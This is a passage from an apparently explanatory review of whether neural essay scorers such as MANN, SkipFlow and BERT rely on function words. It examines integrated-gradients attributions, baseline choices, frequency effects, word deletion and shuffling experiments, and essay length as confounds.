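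*Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) averages the importance of words by part of speech in two models trained on tasks that depend on meaning, though it does not study essays. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs scored higher than determiners such as "the", conjunctions, and adpositions, which in English are mostly prepositions. Pronouns also scored high, even though they are function words. A similar calculation for MANN would need only the attributions that Parekh and colleagues had already computed, and it would show whether the words at the top of the list are typical of the rest.

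### Other studies of essay scorers

No other group appears to have replicated the word-level result. Both preprints use only English essays, so they give no evidence about scorers for other languages, whose grammar may depend less on separate words like "to" and "of".

In a later paper, *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the words that mattered in neural scoring with the words that human graders considered important. The essay studies lack this useful comparison, but the paper covers short answers, where the grader is usually looking for particular information.

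In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to train separate essay scorers for expression and for conventions such as spelling and grammar. They had about 12,700 responses for each of three writing prompts. They then built simpler models to imitate the scorers using readable features of the responses, and applied SHAP to these simpler models. Between 75 and 90 per cent of the 20 most important features were the same for both qualities. The overlap raises separate doubts about whether the scorers distinguish the two, but the analysis uses features of a whole response and doesn't attribute scores to individual words.

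Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) discuss the BERT result in *Beyond Agreement*. They edited essays to see how the scores from BERT and similar models changed, but didn't recompute the attributions. They suspect that the high attributions for stopwords and markers may come from IG itself, which in their view doesn't account for interactions between words and so misses qualities like cohesion and syntax.

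## Could the finding be a product of the measuring method?

IG, or the way researchers summarise its output, could rank function words at the top for reasons other than the weakness Wang and colleagues suspect, even when the scorer doesn't rely on them much. The main problem for the MANN result is that function words are so numerous. The BERT result is more vulnerable to problems with how transformers store information and with the all-zero baseline.

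### Frequency

Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, found that about 370 function words made up 57.1 per cent of the words in more than 50,000 American college admissions essays. Their list includes adverbs such as "really" and "very", and without its adverbs the share is about 53 per cent. Alvero, Lee and colleagues, in *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony*, report function-word shares of 55.8 per cent for applicants to a public university and 50.9 per cent for applicants to a private one.

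More than half of the words in a typical essay are therefore function words, before the scorer has shown any preference for them. In an invented essay of 300 words, with attributions in points on a scale of 1 to 6, the result might look like this:

| | Words | Attribution per word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 160 | 0.010 | 1.60 |
| Content words | 140 | 0.011 | 1.54 |

Function words contribute more to the score in total, although the average content word contributes a tenth more than the average function word. In general, if function words make up a share $p$ of the essay, they contribute more in total unless the average content word contributes more than $p/(1-p)$ times as much as the average function word. When $p$ is 57.1 per cent, that threshold is 1.33.

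The total column shows how much of the score depends on function words, and the average column shows whether a typical "to" adds more to the score than a typical "censorship". Parekh and colleagues' claim that stopwords are "much more important" to MANN seems to be about averages, so a list based on totals wouldn't support it.

The published lists look as if frequency shaped them. A word that occurs once in 100 essays has an average based on a single number, so a ranking by average tends to have odd, rare words at both ends. These lists have hardly any. Very common words fill the positive lists, the negative lists and even the "mostly unattributed" lists. Totals would explain the first two, because frequency enlarges negative totals as much as positive ones. A count of how often a word received almost no attribution would explain the third. (The researchers may instead have used averages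 and dropped rare words.)

They may also have counted how often a word ranked near the top within an individual essay. In their deletion experiment, Singla and colleagues sort each essay's tokens separately. Such a count would also favour common words. If every occurrence had a 2 per cent chance of ranking near the top, a word that occurs 12 times in each essay would do so at least once in about 22 per cent of essays, compared with 2 per cent for a word that occurs once.

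Still, frequency can't be the whole explanation for MANN. "The" is usually the most common word in English, yet it is on MANN's mostly unattributed list, while "to" and "of" are at the top of the positive list. "And" isn't on any of MANN's lists. If every word had the same attribution per occurrence, "the" would probably come first. So MANN seems to treat "to" and "of" differently from "the", but we can't tell from this whether their attribution per occurrence is higher than a typical content word's.

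The researchers could settle this without running the scorer again. They could publish each word's count, total and average attribution, and compare the function words' share of the attribution with their share of the text. In the invented essay, function words get 51 per cent of the attribution but make up 53 per cent of the words, so content words get slightly more attribution per word. The researchers could also shuffle the attributions at random among the words of each essay and rebuild the lists. If "to" and "of" still topped the lists, their place on the original list would not be evidence that the scorer gives them extra weight.

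This also depends on small attributions being accurate. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared IG with the actual effects of ablating tokens in two recent language models. In a sample of ten responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have low attributions, so noise matters more. A difference like that between 0.010 and 0.011 means little for a single word, but it could be meaningful over thousands of words if the errors are random and don't consistently favour one type of word.

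### Credit that belongs to a phrase

IG includes the joint effects of words but divides them among the words involved, like the bonus for "the" and "library" in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues' objection that IG "does not address interactions between tokens" is therefore not quite right as a description of the arithmetic. If a scorer rewarded the phrase "freedom of speech", IG would assign part of that reward to "of", where it would look like credit for a preposition.

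Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, encountered this problem with a RoBERTa-based model, closely related to BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. In a sentence containing "are not lazy", IG put most of the attribution on "not", although the meaning comes from "not lazy". To address this, they grouped words with a grammar parser and added up the attributions in each group. Someone could do the same with essays, so that "of" counted as part of "freedom of speech". The sum would still not show whether the words affected the score together or separately.

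Four runs of the scorer would show this for any pair of words:

$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{without "the"}) - F(\text{without "library"}) + F(\text{neither})$$

In the earlier example this is $7 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 4$, which equals the bonus. A scorer that added up a fixed value for each word would give 0.

MANN probably has joint effects, since the sign of a word's attribution changes from essay to essay. The sentence-shuffling result isn't good evidence against them, because shuffling sentences leaves every phrase intact. Shuffling individual words would break up phrases like "freedom of speech", but it wouldn't remove an effect that depends only on two words both appearing anywhere in the essay, like the bonus for "the" and "library".

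This objection doesn't imply that the true share of function words is smaller than IG suggests, because some of the credit on "speech" may also depend on "of". If joint effects are large, there may be no single correct way to divide a score between function words and content words.

### Context inside a transformer

In BERT, the vector for "the" starts out the same in every essay, apart from information about its position. Each layer then mixes in information from other positions. By the last layer, the vector for "the" may mostly reflect nearby nouns and verbs. An attribution to that last vector measures the effect of whatever information the network has stored there, while an attribution to the starting vector measures the effect of the word itself.

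In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) mention this as a limitation of their own attribution method, which reads vectors inside the network. A full stop might look like the most relevant token only because it has accumulated information from the rest of the sentence. The full stop is the first entry in BERT's positive list.

Whether the objection applies depends on which vectors Singla and colleagues used for their attributions. Their formula uses the gradient with respect to the input essay, and their baseline is an empty input, so they probably used the starting vectors. However, they don't name a layer when describing the method, and they could also have treated BERT's output vectors as the input to the small layer they trained. If they did use the starting vectors, the objection is much weaker for words like "to" and "was". It is also weak for MANN and SkipFlow,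 as long as the attributions for those models refer to the original word vectors.

The start and end markers are a separate problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that they can act as "attention sinks", positions that attract a lot of a transformer's attention regardless of what they mean. Setting a marker's vector to zero could disturb the whole network and change the score a lot, even though the marker carries no information about the student's writing.

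Aghababaei and colleagues avoid this by keeping the markers' real vectors in the baseline, which gives the markers an attribution of exactly zero. Singla and colleagues treated MANN's stored sample essays in the same way, but evidently not BERT's markers. The finding that most of BERT's attribution falls on markers therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Repeating the analysis with the markers held fixed would show how BERT divides the rest of the score among the students' words.

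### The all-zero baseline

IG averages gradients over a path that starts from a baseline input unlike any essay. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in IG's attributions for text, and speculated that a zero baseline doesn't suit word vectors. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) pointed out that a zero baseline may not be neutral, because it could lie very close to the vector of a word with a specific meaning.

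The most relevant evidence comes from *Jacobian Scopes*, which examined the gradients at separate points along the path. In its example, a language model had to predict a word such as "liberal" or "conservative" from a text in which "Columbia" was the decisive clue. Very close to the all-zero input, the gradients were large and fell overwhelmingly on the earliest words. At intermediate points, the highest attributions were often on function words such as "and". The final IG attributions obscured "Columbia", even though the gradient at the full input had highlighted it.

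This mechanism could put function words at the top of a list even if the model doesn't rely on them. But this is a single example from a model that predicts the next word, and the harm varies between models. The paper also ranked words by each method, replaced the top 5 to 20 per cent with padding, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. For a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set of narrative passages, the overall drop was 0.77 for IG, 1.32 for a simpler method that uses only the gradient at the finished text, and 0.34 for random words. With Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, IG and the simpler method were practically tied.

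The best evidence for an all-zero baseline comes from Aghababaei and colleagues, who compared four baselines for their agency model: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average word vector. For each one, they deleted the highest-ranked words to see how much the output changed, then kept only those words to see how much of the output remained. The differences between baselines were small, and the mask token did worst. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output for the baseline is near zero, and the all-zero baseline came closest at almost every text length.

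This is fairly reassuring for BERT, since the agency model also turns a text into a number, but the result may not carry over to essay scorers for two reasons. First, the texts were at most 64 tokens long, while ASAP essays average between 150 and 650 words, and length can matter a great deal. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, the output for an input of mask tokens was 1.36 at a length of 1 and 0.05 at a length of 25. Second, zero on the agency scale is a neutral value between positive and negative, so it makes sense for an input without information to score zero, whereas an essay scorer's zero is the bottom of the scale.

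According to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), IG can also give a token too little credit if the path runs through regions where the output is almost flat, even when changing that token would clearly alter the result. If this happened more often with content words, function words would look more important by comparison, but nobody seems to have checked this in an essay scorer.

Repeating the analysis of MANN and SkipFlow with the average word vector or the "unknown" token as the baseline, instead of zeros, would test whether the finding depends on the baseline. If "to" and "of" stayed at the top of MANN's list under every baseline, the choice of zeros would no longer be a serious objection.

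### Tests with planted shortcuts

All these comparisons are difficult because nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary network, and human judgement can't supply them. Sarpong and Commey note that even methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often fail to pick out the words that people mark as evidence, and the fault may lie with the model rather than the method. A way around this is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network uses it, and see whether the attribution method finds it.

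Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with LSTM and BERT classifiers. In the simplest version, they invented two tokens that never occurred in the real data and inserted one of them into copies of real texts. The inserted token alone determined the label of the copy. The copies made the training set 20 per cent larger. The trained networks then labelled almost all new texts with a planted token correctly, while networks trained on the original data did no better than chance. The planted token therefore had to be the most important one, and a good method should rank it first. The table gives the share of texts in which it did:

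| Network | Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IG, zero baseline, before the sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | IG, zero baseline, after the sigmoid | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BERT | IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| BERT | IG, mask baseline, before the sigmoid | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| BERT | Size of the gradient at the finished text | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

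The LSTM used the same kind of pretrained word vectors as SkipFlow, so IG is probably reasonable to use on SkipFlow. Baselines made of "unknown" or padding tokens gave almost the same results for the LSTM before the sigmoid. The long film reviews, at roughly 200 words, are closest of the three to student essays.

The BERT results are much worse. With an all-zero baseline, which Singla and colleagues also used, IG usually ranked another token above the one that decided the label. It also had exactly the same precision as a method that multiplies each word vector by its gradient at the finished text, so following the whole path brought no benefit. This conflicts with the finding by Aghababaei and colleagues that zeros worked slightly better than the mask token. The planted test seems more convincing because it has a known right answer, whereas deleting words can change the output just by making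 the text strange.

IG was less reliable even for the LSTM when the label depended on two tokens together. In the long reviews, with a zero baseline and attributions computed before the sigmoid, its precision fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the planted token affected the label only if a second token was also present. Real essay scores may depend on many such combinations.

Eshuijs and colleagues used a subtler shortcut in GPT-2, a language model. They put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, together 0.3 per cent of the training data. When they later inserted the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent. They then tested how well attributions separated that name from random names. IG did worse than both their own method and LIME, which removes words at random thousands of times and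 fits a simple linear model to the results.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In one film review Bastings and colleagues show, the token "eastwood" ranked highest in importance by gradient size, lowest by LIME and in between by IG. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained language models so that their explanations relied on the same input words as their answers. The improvements carried over to new subjects, but not from LIME to a version of IG or the reverse. Agreement between IG and a second method would therefore be mildly reassuring about the essay results, but disagreement wouldn't show which method was wrong.

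Attribution methods have even more trouble detecting what is missing from a text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied several methods, including IG, to features inside a language model. The methods located sentiment added to a text fairly well, scoring 0.792 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.520 for sentiment that had been removed. If this also holds for words in essays, the methods might not clearly show that an essay scored low because it lacked an argument, since no word in the essay corresponds to the missing argument.

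None of these tests used MANN, which is neither a plain LSTM nor a transformer. They also test whether IG finds a shortcut that exists, while the worry about MANN is that IG might show a shortcut that doesn't exist. A direct test would replace every function word in the training essays with another function word chosen at random, so that "to" and "of" were no longer related to the score, and then retrain MANN. If IG still ranked them at the top for the retrained scorer, the original ranking would be poor evidence that MANN had learned to reward them.

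## What happens to scores when words are deleted, replaced or reordered?

Changing an essay and rescoring it avoids the main objections to integrated gradients (IG), because it needs no baseline and no path through scaled-down word vectors. Both function-word studies did this, but most of their tests used IG to choose which words to change.

### Deleting words

Parekh and colleagues ranked each essay's words by attribution and deleted them, starting with the lowest-ranked. SkipFlow stayed within one point of its original score with about 31 per cent of the words left, and MANN with about 51 per cent. Singla and colleagues found that BERT kept 95 per cent of its QWK with a quarter of the words deleted. The published curves are for prompt 7, the story about patience, where one point is a small error on a scale of 0 to 30. The researchers report similar results for the other prompts.

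Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers use only 30 to 50 per cent of the words, but this doesn't follow. A scorer can use every word and still give similar scores when half are removed, if many words carry the same information. The researchers also used the scorer's own attributions to choose which words to keep, which gave the shortened essays the best possible chance of keeping their scores.

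When Parekh and colleagues deleted every word, SkipFlow's scores fell by 61 per cent of the scale on average, but MANN's fell by only 20 per cent, or 6 points out of 30. The table below therefore uses their averages to show how much of this fall each scorer avoided when some of the words were left.

| Words kept | SkipFlow: points lost | SkipFlow: share of the words' effect kept | MANN: points lost | MANN: share of the words' effect kept |
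|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 98% | 0.3 | 95% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 88% | 2.4 | 60% |
| 20% | 6.6 | 64% | 4.5 | 25% |
| None | 18.3 | 0% | 6.0 | 0% |

With a fifth of the words, MANN keeps a quarter of the effect, only slightly more than the fifth it would keep if every word counted equally. So the claim that a few words determine the score fits SkipFlow fairly well but hardly fits MANN. MANN's scores stay close to the original mostly because its words never add many points.

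By these figures, an essay that MANN scored 18 would typically still score about 12 with no words in it. If the all-zero IG baseline scores the same as this empty essay, MANN's attributions add up to about 6 points, not to the whole score as both studies assume.

Parekh and colleagues also added words to an empty essay, starting from the top of the list. SkipFlow's score came within a point of the original once 45 per cent of the words were added, and MANN's once 52 per cent were. With 80 per cent of the words, SkipFlow scored four essays in five higher than the complete original. This is hard to reconcile with the deletion test, where removing the bottom 20 per cent almost never raised a score. The researchers point out that attributions change with every word added or removed, so adding words doesn't simply reverse the deletion test. The results may also differ because they deleted the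 words with attributions nearest zero first, but added the most negative words last.

Neither study reports how many of the deleted words were function words. In an example from Singla and colleagues, an essay that had lost 40 per cent of its words still contained "A time that I was patient was last year at cheer competition". Half of those twelve words are function words, roughly the share in ordinary prose.

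Singla and colleagues also compare their deletions with those in an earlier study by three of the same researchers. They could delete 40 per cent of an essay's words, chosen by attribution, and change MANN's score by less than 1 per cent, whereas they say that a similar deletion in the earlier study lowered it by 20 per cent. The two deletions are too different for this comparison to be good evidence that the attributions identify unimportant words. In that study, *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) removed whole sentences, up to a quarter of the essay. About half of their memory network's scores fell, by 22 per cent on average, and the other half rose by 30 per cent.

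### Similar words and shuffled text

Both function-word studies replaced the top and bottom 10 per cent of each essay's words, ranked by attribution, with similar ones. They found the replacements in GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, by choosing words with nearby vectors. In the 2021 version, scores changed by 9.8 per cent for SkipFlow, 2.4 per cent for MANN and 3 per cent for BERT. (The 2020 figure for SkipFlow was 4.8 per cent.)

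The researchers find it surprising that the scores changed so little, since replacing "agility" with "cleverness" in "This exercise requires agility" changes the meaning. But SkipFlow represents words as GloVe vectors, so replacing a word with a near neighbour in GloVe changes its input very little. A function word's nearest neighbour is probably another function word, so this test is weak evidence of how the scorers treat function words compared with content words.

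The shuffling tests don't depend on IG. When the researchers put an essay's sentences in random order, scores changed by 10 per cent for SkipFlow, 2 per cent for MANN and 3 per cent for BERT. Where a score changed, it was about as likely to rise as to fall. Shuffling all the words changed scores by about 7 per cent for SkipFlow and 1 per cent for MANN. Singla and colleagues describe the word-shuffling results as similar across the board.

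Parekh and colleagues attribute SkipFlow's larger change to its reliance on the first 30 per cent of the essay, because shuffling changes which sentences come first. The change may therefore have little to do with coherence. This reliance could also be why shuffling words had less effect than shuffling sentences, even though it damages the text far more. An opening made of words drawn at random from the whole essay is average, while one made of a few sentences from the middle might be unusually good or bad.

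Shuffling an essay's words removes the grammatical role of function words such as "to". If MANN's score barely changes, the score can't depend on "to" connecting the right words. Any effect "to" has on the score must come from something that shuffling preserves, such as how often the word occurs.

### How people scored the changed essays

Singla and colleagues showed 50 of these altered essays, alongside the originals, to two raters with more than five years' experience in language testing, and asked whether the score should change and in which direction. For every kind of alteration except similar-word replacement, both raters always said that the score should fall, and they often commented that they couldn't understand the text. For similar-word replacement, they said the score should fall in 78 per cent of cases.

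The raters didn't say how far the scores should fall. Kabra and colleagues report a survey of 200 people, who lowered the scores of essays with shuffled sentences by 24 per cent on average and those with bad grammar by 39.5 per cent. About 69 per cent of them scored the shuffled essays lower than the originals, and 14.5 per cent scored them higher. The reported fall for random deletion is 38 per cent, but all three figures for deletion are identical to those for adding Wikipedia text, so one of the two rows in the table may be a copying error.

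The survey probably overstates what would happen in a real test. Participants saw the original essay alongside the altered one, which made the damage obvious. A rater who saw only the shuffled version might miss some of it. Still, nobody would expect a rater to give a word-shuffled essay almost full credit for its writing.

Insensitivity to misspelling is desirable in a scorer when spelling isn't meant to count, as in Walsh and Ivan's workplace-skills test. When they randomly altered 30 per cent of the characters in the answers, the average score from their GPT-5-based scorer fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale of 1 to 5.

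### Are the scorers "bag-of-words" models?

Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers are essentially "bag-of-words models". A bag-of-words model uses only how often each word occurs, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. A strict one would give every rearrangement of an essay the same score, and MANN and BERT come close to this in the shuffling tests.

A bag-of-words scorer doesn't have to favour function words. It could count only "censorship" and "offensive".

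Neural networks trained on other language tasks can also be insensitive to word order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the input words of BERT-based classifiers trained on many of the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Between 75 and 90 per cent of the classifiers' correct answers stayed the same. A network is unlikely to learn to use word order if it can do a task well without it.

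But one scorer trained on ASAP, Taghipour and Ng's LSTM, did respond strongly. When Kabra and colleagues altered the grammar, vocabulary or sentence order of essays, it gave 89 per cent of the altered essays lower scores, with an average fall of 23 per cent. It also lowered about 91 per cent of scores, by similar amounts, when they added or deleted sentences. It may therefore have been reacting to any alteration instead of recognising poor organisation or grammar.

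### The opposite result for BERT

Wang and colleagues explicitly disagree with the bag-of-words conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on two datasets of essays by learners of English. TOEFL11 has 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. They also had general-purpose language models score the essays using a written rubric.

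They then made eight counterfactual versions of each test essay. GPT-4 made three of them, by correcting errors, making the language more complex, or making it simpler. Simple programs made the other five. The table gives the average change in TOEFL11 score on a scale of 1 to 5. The three language models on the right were given no example essays.

| Change to the essay | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (70B) |
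|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Add subject–verb agreement errors to half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap the order of 30% of words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Use more complex language | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
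| Use simpler language | −0.69 | −0.35 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Swapping words changes only their order, so a strict bag-of-words scorer would show no change in that row. BERT lost more from swapping than from any other edit, but it lost almost nothing when the sentences were in random order. Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT-type scorers respond to features within sentences but not to how an essay is organised.

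The language models responded less to swapped words and more to shuffled sentences, but their scores were no more accurate. On TOEFL11, GPT-4 had a QWK of 0.38 with the human scores, compared with 0.74 for BERT. GPT-4's written feedback on ELLIPSE essays also reflected organisation poorly. Three annotators compared its feedback on original and altered essays without seeing the essays, and detected swapped words in 80 per cent of cases but sentences shuffled across the essay in only 20 per cent.

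### Why the results differ

The two studies agree about the effect of sentence order. Wang and colleagues report a signed average, in which rises and falls cancel out, while Singla and colleagues appear to ignore the sign. BERT's average change is −0.01, with a confidence interval of about ±0.006. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the scores of individual TOEFL11 essays typically moved by about 0.1 points, or 2.5 per cent of the scale, which is close to the 3 per cent that Singla and colleagues found.

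The studies conflict on word order. BERT's scores fell by 1.26 points, or 32 per cent of the scale, about ten times the change that Singla and colleagues found. The size of the edit can't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues, who found the larger change, moved only about 15 per cent of the words, while Singla and colleagues shuffled all of them.

Some of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues calculated the scores. TOEFL11 labels essays only as low, medium or high, so they counted these as 1, 3 and 5 and weighted them by the probabilities $P_k$ that the model assigned to the three levels:

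$$S = 1 \cdot P_1 + 3 \cdot P_2 + 5 \cdot P_3$$

An essay therefore loses 2 points when the model's prediction moves from a confident "medium" to a confident "low". On ELLIPSE, where the models predicted the score directly, swapping words lowered BERT's scores by 0.57 points, or 14 per cent of the scale. That is still nearly five times the figure from Singla and colleagues.

Training probably matters more. Wang and colleagues adjusted BERT's weights on the essays, while Singla and colleagues probably trained only the final layer, which limits how much the model can learn about bad word order. They don't report whether they repeated the shuffling test on their fine-tuned version. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) shows how much training can change a scorer's response to order on ASAP. Its ordinary scorers did badly on essays with shuffled sentences, but the system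 gave such essays very low scores once it included a coherence model trained on many shuffled essays.

The essays also differ. Learners of English vary widely in their control of grammar, and the rubrics for their tests reward it, so word order should help a scorer fine-tuned on their essays to predict scores. It probably helps less in ASAP, where half of the prompts test reading comprehension. Fine-tuning BERT fully on ASAP and then applying the same word swaps as Wang and colleagues could separate the two explanations.

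### Separating function words from content words

None of these experiments isolates function words. Wang and colleagues' word swaps turn "in the store" into "the in store" and "high branded" into "branded high", so they move both function words and content words. Their agreement errors change "do" to "does", but also "think" to "thinks". Kabra and colleagues come closest. Their grammar test includes wrong articles, such as "an park", and their vocabulary test replaces only words that aren't stopwords. However, the grammar test also changes verbs and word order, and the two tests alter different numbers of words.

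A better test would compare two copies of each essay. From a 350-word essay, the researchers could delete 35 function words in one copy and 35 content words in the other. Both copies would then have 315 words, so length could not explain a difference in their scores. The researchers should also match each deleted function word with a content word deleted from the same part of the essay, because SkipFlow seems to depend heavily on the opening.

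The partners should also be about equally common in the training essays. In essays about library censorship, "books" might be a reasonable match for "because" or "them", but no content word is likely to be as common as "to". For the most common words, the test therefore can't fully separate the effect of being a function word from the effect of being frequent. Comparing "to" and "of" with "the" and "and" would help, since MANN credited only "to" and "of".

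If $f_i$ is the copy of essay $i$ without the function words and $c_i$ the copy without the content words, the average difference over $N$ essays is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F(c_i) - F(f_i)\big]$$

A positive $D$ means that losing function words lowers the score more. The researchers should also compare the absolute changes, so that rises and falls don't cancel out.

$D$ alone wouldn't show that a scorer gives function words too much weight, since an essay without them is worse. Raters should therefore score the same copies, with each rater seeing only one version of an essay. Suppose $D$ is 0.5 points for the scorer. If it is 0.4 for the raters, the scorer is responding much as they do. If it is −0.3, the raters take off more for missing content than for missing function words, and the scorer wrongly does the reverse.

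Deletion also moves the remaining words closer together, so the researchers should repeat the test with placeholders. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) did this in its work on identifying authors, replacing every function word with the same special token. The choice matters, since *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that deleting function words hurt language models' performance on grammar tests more than blocking access to the words while keeping their positions. However, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) warns that both deletion and an "unknown" token can make the text ungrammatical.

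The effects of deleting words are particularly hard to interpret in transformers. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that removing stopwords and punctuation made language models worse at answering exam questions, apparently because the models store context at those positions. A BERT scorer's output might therefore change a lot when "the" is deleted, even if the scorer doesn't reward "the" itself.

Retraining would help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers could remove the function words from the training essays too, train a new scorer, and compare its QWK with that of a scorer trained without the matched content words. If the original scorer does badly without function words but the retrained one does well, the function words contain little that the scorer can't get from the rest of the essay. Small differences could be chance, so the researchers would need to train each version several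 times. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) took a similar precaution with classifiers of legal opinions. It deleted one word at a time, retrained the classifier, and counted a benefit only if it exceeded the variation from splitting the data differently.

*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) trained models to predict the next words of a text from earlier context with only certain kinds of words left in. Keeping only nouns and verbs lost 13 per cent of the useful information in the middle-distance context, while keeping only function words lost far more. Knowing the topic helps a model predict text, but essay raters also care about grammar, so an essay scorer could reasonably give a different result.

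No published study of essay scoring appears to have run the matched test. The ASAP essays are public, as is the code that Parekh and colleagues used for MANN and SkipFlow, so human scoring would be the main expense. Scoring 100 essays and two altered copies of each would take 300 ratings with one rater per copy, or 600 with two.

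## Why would a scorer learn to rely on function words?

If MANN does credit "to" and "of", then essays that used them in certain ways probably scored higher in the training data. Length is the best-supported explanation, because longer ASAP essays score higher and contain more function words. Topic words may also be uninformative when every essay shares a topic, and a scorer may learn little about rare words from so few essays. Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations on MANN, SkipFlow or the BERT scorer by changing the training essays and recomputing the attributions.

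### Essay length

*Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.70 between essay length and human score across the eight ASAP prompts, and 0.59 for TOEFL essays.

They also changed one step in a simple network to see what it could gain from length. Like Taghipour and Ng's scorer, the network added up the recurrent layer's states and divided by the number of words, $M$. Jeon and Strube divided by $\bar M$, the average number of words in essays on that prompt:

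$$\frac{1}{\bar M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} h_t = \frac{M}{\bar M}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} h_t\right)$$

The model now halves the averaged vector of an essay that is half the average length, so length directly affects the last layer. QWK on ASAP rose from 0.736 to 0.766, just above the 0.764 published for SkipFlow. Jeon and Strube inferred from this that part of the performance of the more elaborate networks of the time might come from essay length.

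The prompt-by-prompt results make this less convincing. About 70 per cent of the gain came from prompt 8, the only prompt where length correlates rather weakly with score. QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706 on that prompt, but by an average of only about 0.01 on the other seven. The original network may already have tracked length through its running state, or length may have added little to the information it already had. The change made no real difference on the TOEFL essays.

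Function words could still act as a measure of length. Suppose the number of function words in an essay correlates 0.95 with length, length correlates 0.70 with score, and function words reveal nothing about the score beyond length. Their count would then correlate with the score at

$$0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.67$$

The same calculation works for content words, since longer essays have more of those too. Length therefore doesn't explain a preference for function words as a class, but it does favour individual words that are very common. In an invented set of essays with an average of $\bar M = 350$ words and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 120$, let a word fill each position with probability $p$, independently of the other positions. The correlation between its count and essay length is

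$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{p\,\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,\bar M}}$$

| Counted item | Average count per essay | Correlation with length | Correlation with score through length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All function words ($p = 0.55$) | 192 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| "to" ($p = 0.03$) | 10 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| A word used about once per essay ($p = 0.003$) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Real correlations would be lower because students' styles differ, but the count of "to" would still predict essay length much better than the count of a topic word that most students use once or not at all. "Books" could predict length just as well if students repeated it as often as "to".

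This explanation partly fits MANN, since deleting most of an essay's words removed most of their effect on the score, roughly as it would for a word counter. But "the" should measure length at least as well as "to", and it had little effect on MANN's scores. The explanation fits SkipFlow less well, because a scorer that used "the", "to" and "in" to measure length would reward them, not penalise them.

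### Do stopword counts predict human scores?

Some recent studies include the number of stopwords among the features they use to predict scores, but they don't report how strongly it correlates with human scores on its own. The closest figure comes from *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (Hou, Ciuba and Li, 2025), which uses ten features, including stopword count, chosen because earlier research found that each correlates with essay scores at 0.6 or above.

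All ten are totals that tend to grow with the essay, such as the numbers of words, sentences and characters. A correlation of at least 0.6 is about what length alone would produce in the worked example, so it isn't evidence that stopwords have special value. The number of nouns passed the same threshold. The three features with the highest correlations were the numbers of unique words, lemmas (dictionary forms) and complex words.

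Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025) found in *Context is Enough* that a regression on the same ten features predicted human scores for organisation and cohesion better than a Llama language model that received the rubric. They didn't test the stopword count separately either.

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that one rater's scores correlated 0.50 with the number of coordinating conjunctions, a small group of function words ("for", "and", "nor", "but", "or", "yet" and "so"), and 0.74 with essay length in tokens. Length could account for the whole 0.50 if the conjunction count correlated 0.68 with length, which is easily possible for such common words.

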